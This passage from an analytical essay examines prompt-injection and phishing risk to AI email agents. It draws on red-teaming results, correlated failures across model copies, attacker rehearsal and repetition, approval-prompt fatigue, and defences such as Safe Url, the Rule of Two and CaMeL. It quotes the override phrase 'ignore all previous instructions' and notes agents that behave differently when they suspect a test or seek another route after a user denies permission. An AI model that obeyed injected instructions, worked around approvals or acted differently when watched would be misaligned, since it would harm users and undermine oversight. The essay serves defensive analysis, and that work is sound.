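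| Agent's compliance with adapted messages | Share of adapted misses at which it acts as often as people | Reduction in misses needed if all are adapted | Share if people act on 12.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (five better agents, 1 email of 55) | 77% | 1.3 times | Never |
| 12% (six agents, 21 emails of 180) | 12% | 8 times | Never |
| 45% (two of the weak agents, 5 emails of 11) | 3.1% | 32 times | 28% |
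| 91% (Qwen-Max, 10 emails of 11) | 1.5% | 65 times | 14% |

The choice of model matters more here than any plausible improvement in the filter. With one of the better agents, the user is about as safe as before even if most of the messages the filter misses are adapted, but with Qwen-Max, the user is less safe than before if just 1.5% of them are.

The break-even share also depends on the assumption that agents ignore all ordinary phishing. If an agent complies with just 1% of it, the break-even share at a 45% compliance rate drops from 3.1% to 0.9%. GPT-4o-mini let through about 6% under Litvak's best compromise. An agent that complied with that much would act more often than people, whose rate is 1.4%, even if nobody wrote messages for agents.

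### How common messages aimed at agents are

The best count of messages aimed at agents comes from web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. Checking the matches left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

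Most of these were not attempts at fraud. In about 80% of cases, the site's own operator had added the text. In a collection that also drew on other sources, the most common instruction was to return random numbers, which would mainly annoy a company copying the site's content. Others were meant to protect data, detect bots or improve someone's reputation.

The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained them. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

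For email, the only figure is a rough one from Sublime Security, a company that sells email security. Its Bertiger and Wescott write that they see headline-making prompt injection less than 1% of the time, but don't say what this is a percentage of. Far more often, they find hidden text meant to mislead an AI-based filter. One scam about expiring cloud storage contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size letters, so that a filter would take the email for ordinary marketing. Another contained a passage from a romance novel. Such text is meant to make filters miss more scams, but somebody still has to act on the email for the scam to work.

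Both counts probably miss the most dangerous messages. A search for typical phrases finds "ignore all previous instructions" but would miss Derek Ashford's request for a token, because a colleague could have written the same email. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether an attacker wrote such an email for an engineer or for the engineer's agent, so the true value of s is unknown.

A small share of the mail attackers send could also become a large share of what gets through. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a filter misses 0.1% of crude messages and 5% of careful ones, and that the adapted messages are the careful ones. If attackers adapted only about one in 1,560 of the messages they sent, adapted messages would make up 3.1% of the misses. A figure of "less than 1%" could still mean a share far above one in 1,560.

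Present counts also don't predict future ones well, because few inboxes now have an agent that can act. Bertiger and Wescott expect attacks on such agents to remain rare until the agents are common. An attacker who has to choose between luring people and luring agents will write for whichever group reads more of the mail.

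## One model in many mailboxes: shared failures and repeated attempts

An AI agent can be a greater risk than the person it replaces even if it complies with malicious messages just as often. Employees differ from one another, but a provider may run the same model in millions of mailboxes, so an email that deceives one copy will probably deceive others.

Suppose an attacker sends one email to 10,000 mailboxes and the filter misses every copy. If the readers are people who each have a 1.4% chance of acting, independently of the others, about 140 of them will act. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number varies between campaigns, is

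√(10,000 × 0.014 × 0.986) ≈ 12

so the number will nearly always be between 105 and 175. Now suppose the readers are identical agents, which either all act on an email or all ignore it, and that 1.4% of emails make them act. The average is still 140 per campaign, but the standard deviation is

10,000 × √(0.014 × 0.986) ≈ 1,175

All 10,000 agents act in 14 of the 1,000 campaigns, and none act in the other 986. This is a shared failure, in which many copies of a system fail on the same input because they are alike.

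People's clicks aren't fully independent either, because some emails are more convincing to everyone. If an attacker picked one of the ten emails from the UC San Diego trial at random and sent it to 10,000 similar employees, about 1,265 would click on average, with a standard deviation of about 940. The standard deviation would be only 33 if employees clicked independently, and about 3,300 for identical agents with the same average. More than two-thirds of the staff didn't click on even the vacation email, the most successful of the ten, whereas an email that works on one of the identical agents works on all of them.

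### What the average leaves out

The loss formula gives the two groups of 10,000 readers the same average loss if later controls stop the same share of attacks in both, but they probably won't. A bank's fraud team that can pursue 140 stolen payments in a day can't pursue 10,000, so d, the chance that later controls fail, rises when many failures happen at once. A firm can also go bankrupt from a single large loss that it could have survived as smaller losses spread over time.

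A firm also learns less about the risk from experience when its agents are identical. If there is one such campaign a month, a firm that relies on employees sees about 140 of them act in the first month and can estimate what to expect. A firm with identical agents has an 84% chance of seeing no failure in the first year, and its managers may well conclude that the agent is immune.

Sometimes, though, shared behaviour protects the firm. When 100 employees each have a 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 76%. For 100 identical agents it is still 1.4%, because an email that doesn't fool one doesn't fool any of them. If one click can let an attacker into the company's network, the identical agents are much safer, as long as the attacker can't find out in advance which emails work.

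### How alike the copies are

Real agents are neither identical nor independent. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may comply with an email on one occasion and ignore it on the next. Operators also give their agents different instructions, which in Litvak's tests could make the same model very safe or very easy to fool. Inboxes differ too, and EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the malicious email.

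Randomness protects less than one might hope. Suppose that 2.8% of emails can deceive an agent and that each copy complies with such an email half the time. The average compliance rate is still 1.4%, but an email that works at all now succeeds in about 5,000 of the 10,000 mailboxes. The table compares this case with the two extremes, and with a company that divides its mailboxes equally among five models whose failures are unrelated:

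| Readers of 10,000 mailboxes | Standard deviation | Chance that anyone acts | Number who act when that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 12 | Almost 100% | About 140 |
| Five unrelated models | 525 | 6.8% | Usually 2,000 |
| One model that complies half the time with 2.8% of emails | 825 | 2.8% | About 5,000 |
| Identical agents | 1,175 | 1.4% | 10,000 |

The average is 140 in every row. Using several models makes failures smaller but more frequent, and it helps only if an attack on one model doesn't work on the others.

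Tan and colleagues tested this by giving each of their six agents the emails optimized against the other five. No set of emails worked on all six, since Claude Sonnet 5 never complied. On average, agents complied with 29% of the phishing emails optimized against them and 13% of those optimized against another agent, a drop of a little over half. Some sets were no less effective against a different agent. For example, the emails optimized against Grok 4.20 succeeded 25% of the time against Grok and 58% of the time against Qwen3.7-Plus. Each set had only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so the individual figures are rough.

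*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reports much larger numbers from a public contest. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. One success is a low bar with about 19,000 attempts per model. A more useful finding is that attacks developed against the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. The contest's paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the companies that train such models have access to the same evidence.

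A company that uses five models therefore gets less protection than the table suggests. An attacker who targets the most resistant model may produce an email that deceives several of them.

### Rehearsing in private

An attacker targeting an agent can test whether an email works before sending it to any victim. The attacker can subscribe to the same product, connect it to a mailbox full of invented mail, and try different versions of the email until one succeeds, then send only that version to the victims.

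Tan and colleagues defend publishing their method partly by arguing that anyone who can run an automated test against commercial models already has this ability. OpenAI gave the same advantage to the model that searches for attacks on Atlas by letting it test attacks on a simulated agent, which OpenAI calls "try before it ships".

Spammers have always been able to test their mail on filters by opening accounts with the large mail providers, but they had no copy of the intended victim to test it on. A criminal may try out a lure on other employees, though any of them might report it, and their reactions only suggest how the victim will behave.

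This means an agent can be less safe than a person even if both comply 1.4% of the time. That rate is an average over emails. If 1.4% of candidate emails deceive a set of identical agents, an attacker who tests them in private will need to try about 71 on average to find one that works. The attacker then sends the victims only that email, so h in the loss formula is close to 100%. A person's rate doesn't rise this way because the attacker can't learn beforehand which message will deceive that person.

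The copy of the model on which an attacker rehearses lacks the victim's mail and the employer's instructions, and it may be a different version. CAISI's earlier experiments suggest that an attacker can often succeed without these details. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while doing an ordinary task.

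This version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on other, held-back tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack, although they weren't designed for those settings.

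The 81% figure comes from a model that is long out of date, but the size of the jump is still a warning about any product whose developer has tested it only against old attacks. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.5, from April 2026, covered prompt injection only through known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services.

Defences added around a model have done no better against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against attempts to make a model break its own rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Defending is difficult because the defender has to release something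 first, and the attacker can then take time to study it.

### How much repetition helps

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 459. The same arithmetic applies to people, and 56% of the UC San Diego staff had clicked at least once after eight months. But sending one person 100 emails takes a long time, and the filter or the recipient could catch any of them. An attacker who rehearses can make 100 attempts in an afternoon without anyone at the target company seeing them.

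Tests on real agents show that repetition helps attackers, but less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times. VentureBeat gives figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without added safeguards. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI also repeated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times, for five malicious tasks ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

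| Model tested | Success after one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The predictions are too high because the attempts are correlated. An agent that has resisted an attack 50 times in some situation is probably hard to deceive there, so the next attempt has a worse than average chance. A simple model fits the Opus 4.5 figures well. In it, attacks never succeed in 37% of situations, and each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in the rest. The overall success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. Other mixtures might fit too, but in this model the attacker has succeeded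 by the hundredth attempt in nearly every situation where success is possible, and going further requires a new kind of attack instead of more repetition.

Correlated outcomes make repeated attempts on one agent less productive, but they also make an attack that succeeded on one copy likely to succeed on others in the same situation. The first effect is therefore little reassurance to someone with 10,000 mailboxes.

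Newer models do much better. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, less often than an attacker with one attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic published it and competes with the maker of GPT-5.6 Sol, though the test is Gray Swan's. Schneier still thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but he acknowledges that developers are getting much better at blocking it in particular cases.

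How often attacks succeed depends on the product as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted programming environment. Through the graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with Anthropic's safeguards on. A model's good score in one product is therefore weak evidence about how an email agent built on the same model will perform.

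Many failed attempts also do not prove that an agent is safe. Willison (2026) discussed a test in which all 6,000 attempts to hijack one assistant failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. Willison agreed that the way developers train their models seems to have made these attacks much harder, but noted that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

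### When every agent reads at once

Reports and recalls protect people because they read their mail at different times. If 10,000 agents each handle a new email within a minute of its arrival, all of them will finish before anyone notices that something is wrong.

A sudden shared failure is at least easier to notice. A bank should spot 10,000 transfers to one account in a minute more easily than 140 spread over a day. But stolen documents don't pass through a central institution that could notice a surge, and an attacker worried about the bank noticing can send the email to fewer mailboxes or have the money sent to many accounts.

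### One update for every mailbox

Because copies of an agent are so similar, one email can deceive them all, but a developer can also fix them all with one update. After OpenAI's attacking model found the weakness behind the resignation letter, the company retrained the agent and gave the new version to all Atlas users. No employer can update its staff this way, and training at UC San Diego Health hardly changed how often employees clicked phishing links.

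Model updates can have much larger effects. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in Gray Swan's test succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, released about two months later. In tests of browsing agents in Anthropic's own software, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the next version, released in September, as even more resistant.

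Not every update helps this much. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5, with 20.0% within 15 attempts compared with 20.8%. The other two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than either, at 30.4% and 43.9%, so a company that moved its mailboxes to one of those could make all of them less safe at once. Companies that run their own copy of a model, or stay on an old version because their software depends on it, don't benefit from the repair until they switch.

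An update also spreads any new weakness to every mailbox. For example, Bankr's program stopped blocking orders from Grok when the company left the block out of a new version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

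Developers rely on tests to find such weaknesses before release, and the tests may be getting harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models were more likely than its other recent ones to say they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model resists malicious emails better in a test than in an inbox, the developer will overestimate the safety of every mailbox that uses it.

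## Asking a person to approve the agent's action

A developer who can't be sure that a model will resist every malicious message can make the agent ask its user before it sends data or money. This gives the user back the chance to stop a harmful action. If the agent reads every message, the chance h that a malicious message causes harm is the agent's compliance rate c multiplied by a, the chance that the user approves the harmful action. A prompt that users always approve therefore doesn't lower h.

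### Deciding to click and deciding to approve

In the earlier example of a supplier whose bank details had supposedly changed, an employee without an agent would read the email, open the company's banking program and type in the new account number. An employee with an agent only presses a button. The two decisions compare as follows:

| | Recipient of a phishing email | Approver of an agent's action |
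|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The sender, the wording, the link or attachment | A short description of the action, often in the agent's words |
| Where the request comes from | Somebody outside, often unexpectedly | The person's own agent, during a task the person requested |
| What the person can notice | An odd address, an unusual request, a tone that doesn't fit the sender | A wrong recipient, amount or file, or an action unrelated to the task |
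| What the attack needs from the person | To start something | To let something continue |
| What happens if the person does nothing | The attack fails | The attack fails, but the person's own task stops too |

The last difference probably matters most. In Verizon's median campaign, 98.6% of recipients don't click. Some of them are busy, uninterested or behind on their mail, and they protect their employer just as well as the suspicious ones do. A busy approver is more likely to approve the action, because that is the quickest way to finish the task. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, describe this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

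The approver also doesn't see the message, so they miss the clues in the sender's address and wording. But the prompt names a specific action just before it happens, which makes some attacks easier to spot. For example, almost any user would be suspicious of a prompt to send a resignation letter that nobody asked for. The supplier fraud is harder to catch because the prompt looks identical to one for a genuine payment.

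An attacker who has deceived the agent may also be able to influence how the approval prompt describes the action. A refusal may not end the attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to finish the job after a user denies them permission. A deceived agent may therefore ask the user to approve a slightly different action.

### Why rejecting prompts comes to seem pointless

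Suppose, with invented figures, that one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, and that a fairly careful user rejects half of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, the user decides as follows:

| | Prompts | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 50 of the 2,048 rejections, about one in 41, stop an attack. The other 1,998 just delay the user's own work. A user who approved everything without reading would make the right decision 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the careful user.

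So people learn from experience not to bother. At 100 prompts a day, the careful user stops an attack about once every 20 working days and may never know it, since a blocked attack can look like an ordinary mistake by the agent. People respond less and less to a signal that recurs without consequence (habituation), so the 2% and the 50% will probably both fall over time.

A better agent could make this worse. Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to agents. If a developer trains an agent to resist more attacks, fewer of its approval prompts are for harmful actions, and the person reviewing them has even less reason to pay attention. A rise in a may then cancel part of the improvement in c.

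### How often users approve

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

People who accept nearly every prompt may still be reviewing carefully, because if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

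Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval by the user had contributed to 80 of the incidents. In another 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

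### How many harmful actions people catch

To measure directly how often people reject a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people becoming used to approving them.

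The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It used the result to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. That model blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six commands that it allowed, so combining the two would have blocked 89.6%. In October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would also use auto mode by default.

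Programmers reading commands are not very similar to people supervising an email assistant. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. One group of 34 people had to approve every action.

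The 34 participants in this group approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because the agent was overeager rather than under attack, and some of its extra actions were reasonable. Thirty participants let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Still, 12 let it read private messages it didn't need. Participants spent an average of eight seconds on each action.

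In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help. In their main example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

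Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four types of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
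| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the gain from the final sentence is uncertain because the difference between the last two groups was small enough to be chance. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. The experiment can't show how they would behave after hundreds of harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the rates for the best prompt would mean that users rejected 187 harmless requests for every attack they stopped. Few users would keep rejecting requests that often.

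Li and colleagues studied people who were not expecting an attack. Their 303 participants worked on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, using agents that the researchers' attacks manipulated. Afterwards, participants answered neutral questions about whether anything had seemed unusual. Of those who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, compared with 25% of those who were interrupted at a suspicious output by an alert they had to acknowledge. In the email task, where the agent leaked information and deleted the evidence, the alert raised the rate only from 9.3% to 15%. These differences are rough because the study reports its group sizes inconsistently. Some participants also took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe, and trusted it more.

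Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Twenty-two people were given tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. They did half of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other half. Manipulation succeeded less often under supervision than when people worked alone for ten of the 16 designs, and more often for two, with no difference for the other four. For the pre-ticked box, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order.

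Part of that improvement came from Operator avoiding many of the designs by itself. In its own test, it had stopped to ask the user about five of them. People supervising it avoided those five about 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Asking the user was useful, but the user often fell for the same trick.

### What a prompt does to the compliance rate

These values of a can be combined with the compliance rates from the tests of agents on adapted phishing emails: 1.8% for five of the better agents, 12% across the larger set of optimised emails, and 45% for two of the weaker agents. The table gives h, assuming that the agent reads every message and that every harmful action triggers a prompt:

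| Approval rate for harmful actions (a) | h if c is 1.8% | h if c is 12% | h if c is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% (Anthropic, dangerous commands) | 1.6% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| 55.0% (Hossain and colleagues, short description) | 1.0% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| 40.3% (Yan, actions beyond the task) | 0.7% | 4.8% | 18.1% |
| 24.2% (Hossain and colleagues, combined effect) | 0.4% | 2.9% | 10.9% |

None of the prompts brings a weak agent's failure rate close to 1.4%, the rate at which people click in a typical test campaign. The prompts bring the rate below 1.4% only for an agent that was already close. An approval prompt is therefore a useful addition to an agent that is already resistant, but it can't make up for a weak one.

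The real protection may be even weaker, because some harmful actions never trigger an approval prompt. EchoLeak sent data out by loading an image, which products don't ask users to approve.

### Fewer prompts, with more in them

In the base-rate example, prompts would also be more useful if the agent asked about fewer harmless actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If the same cut in the example removed only prompts about harmless actions, one rejection in seven would stop an attack instead of one in 41. If the agent stopped asking about 98% of harmless actions, more than half of all rejections would stop an attack, and users would have a good reason to read the prompts.

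There is little direct evidence that making prompts rarer helps. In another of Yan's groups, a model automatically approved eight of the 11 required actions, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for actions beyond the task. They approved 46% of those seven actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 prompts. But each session took only about two minutes of a participant's attention, too little for much fatigue to develop. An experiment that lasted weeks, with a harmful request every few hundred prompts, would be a much better test.

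Approval prompts should be reserved for actions that the user can't undo. A user can find an email that an agent wrongly archived, but may not be able to reverse a bank transfer or recall a leaked document. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, and that developers keep the strongest warnings for cases where recovery is difficult. If a supplier's account number was changed yesterday because of an email, the payment prompt should show the number and how it changed, since the amount and the supplier's name wouldn't reveal the change. When an agent is about to send a file, the prompt should show what data it contains and where they came from.

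OpenAI's design for Atlas partly follows this. The agent asks users to approve certain consequential actions, such as purchases and emails, rather than every step, so Atlas users would probably catch more than the 13.6% detection rate from Claude Code suggests. OpenAI tells users to check both the action and any data it would share before they confirm.

This is sound advice for errors that are visible in the prompt, such as tax documents addressed to a stranger. It has two weaknesses as a general defence. The first is that people who mean to be careful may not notice more than others do. In Li and colleagues' study, 8.3% of those who said they often double-checked an AI's work noticed the attacks, compared with 8.2% of those who said they checked less often. In the phishing-training trial, advice to look carefully also had little effect on clicking.

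Checking also fails when people don't know what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising programming agents whose work contained defects that caused no visible error. In the first round, participants investigated further in 92% of cases but resolved only 28% of the defects. In the second round they resolved 51%, apparently because they chose better checks rather than checking more often. Telling people to ring the supplier on a number they already had before approving a new account would therefore help more than telling them to review the request carefully.

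### The labour that prompts give back

People use agents to save work, and each approval prompt gives some of that work back to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that with frequent prompts, a user can't start a large task and walk away. If an agent has to wait two hours for its user to return from a meeting, the task is delayed by two hours, even if the decision takes eight seconds.

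Reviewing 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the user rejects 76% of the harmful ones, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best prompt, the user spends about 12 hours reading prompts for each attack stopped. That would be worthwhile for a finance officer whose agent prepares large payments, because the average loss per business email compromise complaint is about $123,000. Someone whose agent sorts newsletters and accepts meeting invitations would be better off reading the mail themselves.

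## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A fixed limit on an agent's powers works even when nobody is paying attention. If an agent can't pay out more than £100 a day, an attacker who deceives it gets at most £100 a day, however convincing the email. Such a limit reduces the average loss from a successful attack (v) or the chance that later controls fail (d). It doesn't change the chance that the agent acts on a missed message (h).

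### The customer-service worker

In its March 2026 post on resisting prompt injection, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie, for example by claiming that a refund never arrived, and some make threats. The employer expects the worker to give in sometimes, so its software caps refunds and flags messages that look like phishing. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position, and to build those.

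OpenAI's reason is that attacks are hard to detect. Some companies use a second system to classify incoming text as malicious or harmless before it reaches the agent. According to OpenAI, these systems usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. A refund cap limits the loss even when nobody detects the attack.

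Suppose the worker can refund up to £50 per request, and one lie in 100 succeeds. Each lie then costs the employer at most 50p on average. If customers discover a story that always works, the cost rises to as much as £50 per lie, so the employer also needs a limit on how many refunds the worker can give in a day. With both limits, the employer knows the most it can lose in a day without knowing how persuasive the liars are.

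The comparison no longer holds when many copies of an agent fail together. If 10,000 copies can each refund £50, one email that deceives them all could cost £500,000. A company with that many agents therefore needs a limit on their combined refunds as well as on each agent's.

### Guarding the way out

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where limits should go. A source is any way an attacker can influence the system, such as an incoming email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink. An inbox agent has to read mail from strangers, so its developer can't close that source but can add a check before each sink.

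One sink is the loading of web addresses. As in EchoLeak, an agent can leak a secret just by requesting an address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains its defence, called Safe Url:

1. The agent is about to load a web address without the user's involvement.
2. The software looks for that exact address in an index of public web pages. OpenAI's crawler builds the index without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
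3. If the address is in the index, the agent loads it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another way or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, but one that the agent has just put together might. OpenAI chose to check the exact address rather than rely on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can use a trusted address to send the agent to a hostile one. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings.

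Data has leaked through sites on trusted lists. In EchoLeak, the attackers' image passed through a Microsoft address on Copilot's approved list (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only listed sites, but one of them was Anthropic's service for developers. Willison describes how researchers made the agent upload a user's files to an account on that service that an attacker could control.

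OpenAI claims only that Safe Url stops an agent from quietly leaking data through a web address. A page that passes the check may still contain lies or malicious instructions. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who had reported the problem to OpenAI in 2023 calls the defence a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible. The defence also works only in products that use it, and OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

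### Removing one ability

A more drastic approach is to remove every path from source to sink. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks users who connect tools to an agent themselves can stay safe only by never combining all three.

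Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision.

Meta's rule covers more than data theft. An agent that pays a thief's invoice may reveal nothing private, so the trifecta doesn't describe the attack well. But the agent has read untrusted mail, has access to a bank account and has changed the account's balance, so it has all three of Meta's properties.

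Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's mail and sends replies. Its developer can remove any one of the properties:

| What the developer removes | How Email-Bot then works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It can't help with mail from strangers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | It can't do the job the user wants |
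| Free outward communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each new message | It can't answer new contacts alone |

Letting an agent read email only from trusted senders gives limited protection. The "Customer PO" email came from a real business account, so it would have got through if the victim had dealt with that business before. Restricting who the agent can email has a similar flaw, because an attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox can read whatever the agent sends there.

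Developers can also wrongly believe they have removed an ability. Cline's agent could not publish software, but it shared stored files with a nightly job that could. Without approval, the agent in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail only to the user's own inbox, but Willison reports that when the user opened a message, images in it could send data to an attacker.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* is a setting that limits ChatGPT's tools for connecting to the web and other services. ChatGPT can still read malicious instructions, for example in an uploaded file, but it is much harder for an attacker to use them to send data out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the mode turns off live browsing and image retrieval, and calls this a significant trade-off. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will stop all data leaks, partly because users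 may leave connected apps switched on.

### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

An agent can keep all three abilities if strangers' text has no say in how it uses them. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

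1. One language model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
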